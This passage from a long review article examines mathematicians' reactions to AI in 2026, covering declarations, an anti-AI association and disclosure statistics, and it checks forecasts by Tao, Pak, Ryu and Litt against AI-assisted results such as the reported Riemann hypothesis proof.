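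Venkatesh, the most cautious person quoted in the feature, is not among the 25, and neither are Gowers and Tsimerman. Venkatesh's absence could have many explanations, but Gowers explained his own. He agreed that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn from problems they fail to solve, but he thought the declaration came close to saying that the right attitude is to put understanding first. He argued that mathematicians lie on a spectrum, from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He belongs to a large group whose temperament he did not want to call wrong. He also feared that the community might become bitterly divided.

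M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, was harsher in the second response that Proofs and Prompts published. He wrote that nobody should be surprised that large corporations have different aims from mathematicians. He found the complaint naive, especially as prominent mathematicians such as Tao had spent years encouraging colleagues to use AI. He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities judge postdocs by publication lists and journals compete for results. He wrote that it would be strange to build institutions that reward output and then blame machines for producing so much of it. He wanted the medallists to use their influence to change how the profession rewards people.

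The declaration says that mathematics will have to adapt but proposes no change to hiring or publishing, which is a serious gap. The medallists wrote it in about a week, and Tao regretted that there had been no time for the kind of consultation that went into the Leiden Declaration. Still, more than 7,200 people signed the medallists' declaration within five days.

### Organised opposition

Some mathematicians want to go further than a declaration. When Kakaes launched his column in September, he wrote that some were calling for resistance to AI, or even for "total opposition to the use of artificial intelligence in mathematics". His April feature quotes nobody with such a view.

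The largest organised group is the Association for Human Mathematics, which began that same month. Its members publicly commit not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. They can also promise to avoid AI in their core mathematical work, but this is optional. The commitment not to work for AI companies would exclude Ryu, Ono and Charton, though not Tao or Vakil.

The Association for Human Mathematics argues that mathematics depends on expertise, which people develop by writing and thinking carefully, and that they will stop developing it if machines write and other machines read. The group also objects to AI's effects on society and the environment, so even a perfectly accurate model would not satisfy it. It has set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy, the areas that Doğan accused the medallists of neglecting.

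After OpenAI released its 722 papers in October, the Association for Human Mathematics, in *Statements* (2026), called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It noted that OpenAI had claimed the support of an advisory group on mathematics and AI, but that the group had asked companies not to test advanced problems on their internal models at all.

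By 21 October the association had 1,008 members, 654 of whom did research without AI, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026). So about a third of an organisation founded to resist AI had not promised to give it up. Some of them may never use it, but the figure suggests that many critics object more to the companies than to the tool.

Some people refuse to use AI on their own, without joining a group. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes working with Saul Freedman, who made clear from the outset that he wanted no AI in their joint research. The two announced an answer to the semiregularity problem, a question about highly symmetric networks that dozens of papers had addressed over several decades. Mathematicians can evidently still do good work without AI, at least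 for now.

Many views fall between refusal and enthusiasm. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* quotes Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing. She sees fantastic possibilities in AI as an honest and competent research assistant, but says the larger part of what is going on is "a total mess where science itself is under attack".

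### How far do fourteen people represent the profession?

Kakaes chose people who could explain what AI had done, so they are an unusual group. Eight of the fourteen had already published mathematics they found with AI's help. According to Abrishami, only 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged any use of AI in April, the month the feature appeared. Comparing people with papers is rough, but the gap is too wide to be an accident.

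The group is narrow in other ways. All fourteen are men, and ten work in the United States, three of them in one department at UCLA. The article quotes no graduate students, although students have the most to lose if the warnings about training and careers are right. It also quotes none of the researchers who gave up on LLMs.

People may also have been more hopeful in interviews than in private. At the January conference, Kakaes noticed that nervous jokes about becoming obsolete were common, but everyone insisted on the record that AI would be a helpmate.

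A short quotation can also leave out most of what a person thinks. The feature quotes Avigad only on why companies are interested in mathematics. His essay from a month earlier, *Mathematicians in the age of AI* (Avigad, 2026), is much more relevant to the feature's subject. In its abstract, he urges his colleagues to keep up with AI and consider how it will disrupt their work.

Counting disclosures gives a broader picture than interviews. Abrishami found that the share of preprints acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. Only 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, so about three-quarters of those that mentioned AI described a smaller role. In November 2026, Quanta reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. If the two figures measure the same thing, disclosure doubled in about three months, but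 "contributions" could be broader or narrower than "use".

Some of the increase may come from authors who were already using AI and began to admit it. The Leiden Declaration asked mathematicians to disclose their tools in June, in the middle of the period that Abrishami studied. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but still hesitate to say so in a paper because readers might judge them for it.

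In science as a whole, far more papers have used AI than have disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* reports on a study of 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which 76 disclosed using AI writing tools. For every paper that did so, about 40 showed statistical signs of such use. That ratio cannot hold for mathematics in 2026, because 40 times April's 4% disclosure rate is 160% of all papers. Mathematicians must disclose much more readily than the scientists in that study did, though these figures don't show how many still do not.

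Disclosures also measure what people do rather than what they think, which is the feature's subject. A mathematician may use ChatGPT every day and sign a declaration against the company that makes it. Signatures are no better as a measure of opinion, because anyone could sign and nobody knows how many people read the text and decided not to. The Mathathon shows the risk of relying on either kind of number. About as many people applied to take part as signed the letter against it, and within weeks their representatives had agreed on a joint plan.

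## How have the forecasts in the feature fared?

Most of the feature is about what AI had done by early 2026, but four of the mathematicians in it also made forecasts or described limits that later results can test.

| Mathematician | What he told Kakaes | When it can be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Terence Tao | Current AI systems cannot plan a long route and are "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math" | At once, since he described AI as it then was |
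| Igor Pak | Some of the hardest problems, such as whether π + e is a fraction, will stay open for centuries, and AI won't make a dent in them | It could fail any day but cannot succeed for centuries |
| Ernest Ryu | If progress continues, a year or "two or three model releases" will bring substantial discoveries assisted by AI | By April 2027 at the latest |
| Daniel Litt | "Surely in 20 years" AI will produce mathematics that is better than every human mathematician's "in many measurable ways" | 2046 |

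Tao compared mathematics to a range of tall mountains and foothills. People have to climb every step, but they can plan a route to Everest's summit before they set off. He said AI systems were like jumping robots that sometimes get up a six-foot wall no person could climb, but cannot plan ahead. He could imagine them jumping 10 feet, or 100.

Quanta Magazine also reported that nobody Kakaes had spoken with thought AI would replace mathematicians. Testing that prediction requires evidence beyond the number of problems AI solves, because AI could solve a great many and still leave mathematicians with plenty to do.

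### Four famous problems

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly distance 1 apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three such pairs. Four points can give at most five, when two equilateral triangles share a side. Erdős showed in 1946 that a square grid of points gives slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He expected that for any exponent above 1, however close to 1, n raised to that exponent would exceed the number of pairs once n was large enough. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that describes the problem as possibly the best known in combinatorial geometry.

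On 20 May 2026 the company announced arrangements of points that exceed Erdős's limit, disproving his conjecture. For some fixed ε greater than 0, there are ever larger sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances (Computational Complexity, 2026). Will Sawin then showed that an exponent of 1.014114 works. The extra factor over n, n^0.014114, does not reach 2 until n is about 2 × 10²¹. The best upper bound is still n^(4/3) (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*), so nobody knows how fast the number of unit distances can grow.

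People did little to guide this proof. According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), an internal OpenAI model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then improved the exposition with Codex, the company's coding agent. Lijie Chen ran the model. Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had earlier used ChatGPT to search for forgotten solutions to Erdős problems, verified the proof. A group of mathematicians including Litt then published a shorter version that they had checked.

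The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The question was whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where some quantity grows without limit in a finite time. A much simpler equation, u′ = u², shows how this can happen. If u starts at 1, the solution is 1/(1 − t), which reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, then breaks down at t = 1. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations. Kakaes reported that the agents worked autonomously but under the direction of the company's mathematicians. Because a long research programme had made the result possible, a dispute over credit followed. Leading formalizers have little doubt that the solution, which has a Lean proof, is correct.

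The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million. The standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is about 130 too many. The hypothesis implies that when estimating the number of primes below any x above 2,657, the error is less than √x × log x/(8π), where log is the natural logarithm. For a million, that limit is about 550. Mathematicians had known for more than a century that the estimate's percentage error approaches zero as x grows, but they could not prove that the error always stays within this limit.

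On 20 November Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. He started from a simpler setting in which two ideas worked together, and guided the search towards a similar situation for the real problem. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. He published no conventional paper, and admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

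The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein later ran his own computer checks, which confirmed both that proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. The shorter version is less than half a per cent as long as the original, so most of the original's 17 million lines were evidently unnecessary.

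The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a separate question from the one Perelman answered, says that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the ordinary sphere under stretching and bending also matches it smoothly, without corners or creases. In 1956 John Milnor found counterexamples to the corresponding statement in seven dimensions. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the four-dimensional conjecture by constructing counterexamples, known as "exotic" spheres, with the main result proved in Lean. GeekRadar reported this in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. By 5 December mathematicians had had only a day to study the papers, so their confidence rested mainly on the formal proof.

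### Tao's Everests

Tao's description of AI was fair when he gave it. The feature's examples were a one-page argument about Nesterov's method, a pattern in card orderings and a theorem that Vakil thought he could have proved himself. First Proof's February batch consisted of short lemmas.

Still, readers could easily have taken "nowhere near" to mean that the summit was many years away. The Riemann hypothesis is surely one of the Everests of mathematics, and an AI system helped to prove it 221 days after the feature appeared. Dedicated forecasters did no better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that one week before the proof, forecasters still expected it around 2035. Yudkowsky did not say which forecasters he meant.

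Tao's reason, that AI cannot plan a long route, has held up a little better. Alpöge had wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis since his student days, and he chose the approach that led to a proof. OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. The unit distance proof needed the least guidance and is perhaps the best fit for Tao's image of a jumping robot, since the model reached it in one leap.

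But Claude did far more than get past one obstacle that Alpöge had led it to. Alpöge says he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later part of the proof, so he could not have planned that part in detail. Ten thousand agents working on one problem must also divide up the work somehow, and the mathematicians cannot have directed each of them step by step. By the autumn, AI could at least carry out long parts of a proof after people had chosen the direction.

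Tao soon stopped describing AI this way. In his August essay, he assumed that AI would do a reasonable share of research tasks, and the declaration he signed in September said it could already solve major outstanding problems. He remained cautious about how to measure its abilities. Adamczewski and Bloom quote his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, where he said that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions".

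He also predicted in the feature that mathematicians would be able to work on thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically, and this came true almost literally. For its October release, OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted results on 372 of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions (about 234, or 6% of the problems tried) and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Leech et al. very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

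The statistical study is harder to do because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders can learn little about why the model succeeded on some problems and failed on more than 3,600 others. That information might have been more valuable to mathematicians than many of the theorems.

### Pak and π + e

Pak's example is the question of whether the sum of π and e, 5.859874…, equals a fraction of two whole numbers. Computing more digits can't settle it, because that can rule out fractions with small denominators but always leaves larger denominators to try.

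A short argument shows how little mathematicians can prove here. The numbers π and e are the two solutions of

x² − (π + e)x + πe = 0.

If π + e and πe were both fractions, π would solve an equation whose coefficients were all fractions. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that π solves no such equation. So at least one of π + e and πe is not a fraction, but this argument doesn't establish which.

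None of the four famous results decides the question, so none tests Pak's example directly. His broader claim, that AI would make no dent in certain Everests, is harder to defend. He did not give Quanta a list, and he may have meant only problems for which nobody has a promising approach. The Riemann hypothesis did have one. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of it for a different number system, and Alpöge described his argument as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's proof of that version.

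Even so, Pak's statement that "This is not something that AI would be able to do" would be a very strong claim about any precisely stated problem. He was also confident that people would eventually solve these problems, if humanity survives. For both predictions to be right, AI would have to stay useless on the problems for centuries while human mathematicians kept getting closer. After 2026, it seems more likely that AI and human mathematicians will succeed or fail together.

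### Ryu's year

Ryu's forecast came true within 37 days of the feature's publication. The unit distance result was the kind of substantial discovery he had in mind, and it was more than "assisted by AI" because the model found the proof alone. Gowers called the solution without doubt a "milestone in AI mathematics", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

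More results followed in August, when OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems, found by an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000, or $200 each, at the public prices of an existing model. The estimate leaves out the work of the people who then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help.

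Ryu was working at OpenAI by the time the feature came out. If he made the forecast after he joined, he may have known about models that the public had not seen. But he cited how fast models had been improving, which anyone could check, and he gave a date. His forecast was the most accurate of the four, and also the easiest to prove wrong.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Four famous results may not be typical, so a count over a fixed list gives a better idea of the overall pace. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found in early December that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

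Ranking problems by mentions measures how much mathematicians discuss them rather than how hard or important they are. Papers often mention the Riemann hypothesis because their theorems assume it, while a deep question in a small field may get few mentions. One proof can also resolve several related problems. Alpöge's proof covers both the Riemann hypothesis and a generalized form of it, so it would resolve two entries if both were on the list. And if the count includes papers from 2026, excitement over a solution could raise a problem's rank.

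ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead uses LLMs from several companies to rank problems. The LLMs judge which problem in a pair is more important, and a statistical model combines their answers. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 problems. Using AI both to solve problems and to judge their importance can produce numbers that flatter an AI company, but this ranking at least does not depend on how often people write about a problem.

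Deciding what counts as "resolved" is also harder than it sounds. ProofAtlas's edition of 6 October listed 243 of the 500 problems as open with some cases solved, and another 11 as open with a disputed solution. Including partial results could make the total much larger.

Using lists that mathematicians drew up before AI was any good avoids the problem of choosing a list after the fact. METR, which evaluates AI models, suggested this in August in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (METR, 2026). Its examples included David Hilbert's problems, the Millennium Prize Problems and Ben Green's 100 open problems, though it called even this a crude measure. By that measure the autumn was still remarkable, because AI helped settle two of the six remaining Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes and Riemann, within 11 weeks.

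The count does not support the common explanation that AI has succeeded because it is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of the results people had found over the past decade. The October release had a similar share, 78 of 372, or 21%.

None of the weaknesses in the count seems large enough to explain why 32 problems were resolved in half a year, when the previous record was four in a full year. But the count, like other lists of successes, leaves out the failures. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, even the best model failed on nearly all the hard Erdős problems. Although the pace of discovery rose enormously, a public model would still usually have failed to solve a particular hard problem that a mathematician gave it.

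### Litt's twenty years

Litt's forecast has 20 years left, and it already looks too cautious. No mathematician has ever come close to solving as many well-known problems in six months as AI did in 2026. The comparison is not quite fair because a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, while each mathematician works at human speed. But Litt spoke of "AI tools", and tools that can run in parallel are measurably better.

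His criterion was "many measurable ways", however, and AI was still behind in some important ones. The mathematicians who read the Navier–Stokes and six-sphere proofs found the writing dreadful. Referees for First Proof's third batch often found the citations inadequate. Nobody has a good way to measure how well mathematicians or AI choose questions, so that part of the comparison may never be settled.

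In February, the results of First Proof's first batch prompted Litt to write the essay in which he judged AI very likely to be "bigger than the computer". That was a bold conclusion to draw from ten lemmas, but results later in the year have made it look much more reasonable. Litt told Scientific American, "I don't expect, five years from now, to be useless," and said he expected to do the best work of his life with AI tools.

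Only three months after his essay, he wrote that the unit distance result was the first thing AI had produced autonomously that he found "exciting in itself". Earlier results of this kind had interested him mainly for what they suggested about the future.

### Will AI replace mathematicians?

Kakaes reported in April that nobody he had interviewed expected this. By the autumn, some mathematicians, including Jacob Tsimerman, expected it or something close to it. Kit Yates, a mathematician who writes about the subject for the public, thinks people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably their hardest mental endeavour. He compared it to move 37, the famous surprise move by Google DeepMind's AlphaGo against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

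Go players kept their profession after that defeat, but this may be less reassuring for mathematicians than it seems. As djbinder points out, Go is a contest between people, who can keep playing one another however strong the machines become. A theorem needs proving only once, so if an AI system has already proved it, a mathematician can't be first by beating other mathematicians to a proof.

The work that followed the unit distance result is better evidence that mathematicians still have a part to play, because in this case AI gave them more to do. Sawin found an explicit exponent. Litt and his co-authors simplified the proof and made it somewhat more general. Steven Senger had done most of the work on an attack on the upper bound between 2015 and 2021 before getting stuck. He published it unfinished because so many people had suddenly become interested in the problem.

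The October release also drew on ideas that people had developed for other purposes. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different field. He found the trick, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. Although the model needed his idea, he had not thought of using it there himself. He was stunned by the solutions and called them "deeply creative".

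In the same collection, Tim Santens wrote that mathematics as a research discipline would have to undergo "a massive transformation". He had thought one of the October results, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was complete science fiction. Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis about six weeks later.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, gives a reason to keep people involved. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he argues that if the right mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they would use them to do many new things, some of them practical. The one exception he allows is that people might be happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well. If models become better than people at using new ideas, Aaronson's practical argument for human understanding will no longer hold, and the only reasons left will be the pleasure and value of understanding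 for its own sake.

In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, the head of the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping in sport. She writes that mathematicians first asked ChatGPT to check a bibliography or proofread a calculation. Then they could ask it to do the calculation, and later to work out which calculation to do. That last step is close to the planning that Tao thought only people could manage. Gallagher does not blame AI alone, because she thinks mathematicians already valued prizes and publication counts too highly.

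Whether AI replaces mathematicians also depends on decisions by universities and professors. Universities employ mathematicians to teach as well as to do research, so most of the jobs could survive even if AI proved nearly everything. But if many professors follow Tsimerman and stop taking graduate students, the jobs could disappear before AI makes them unnecessary.
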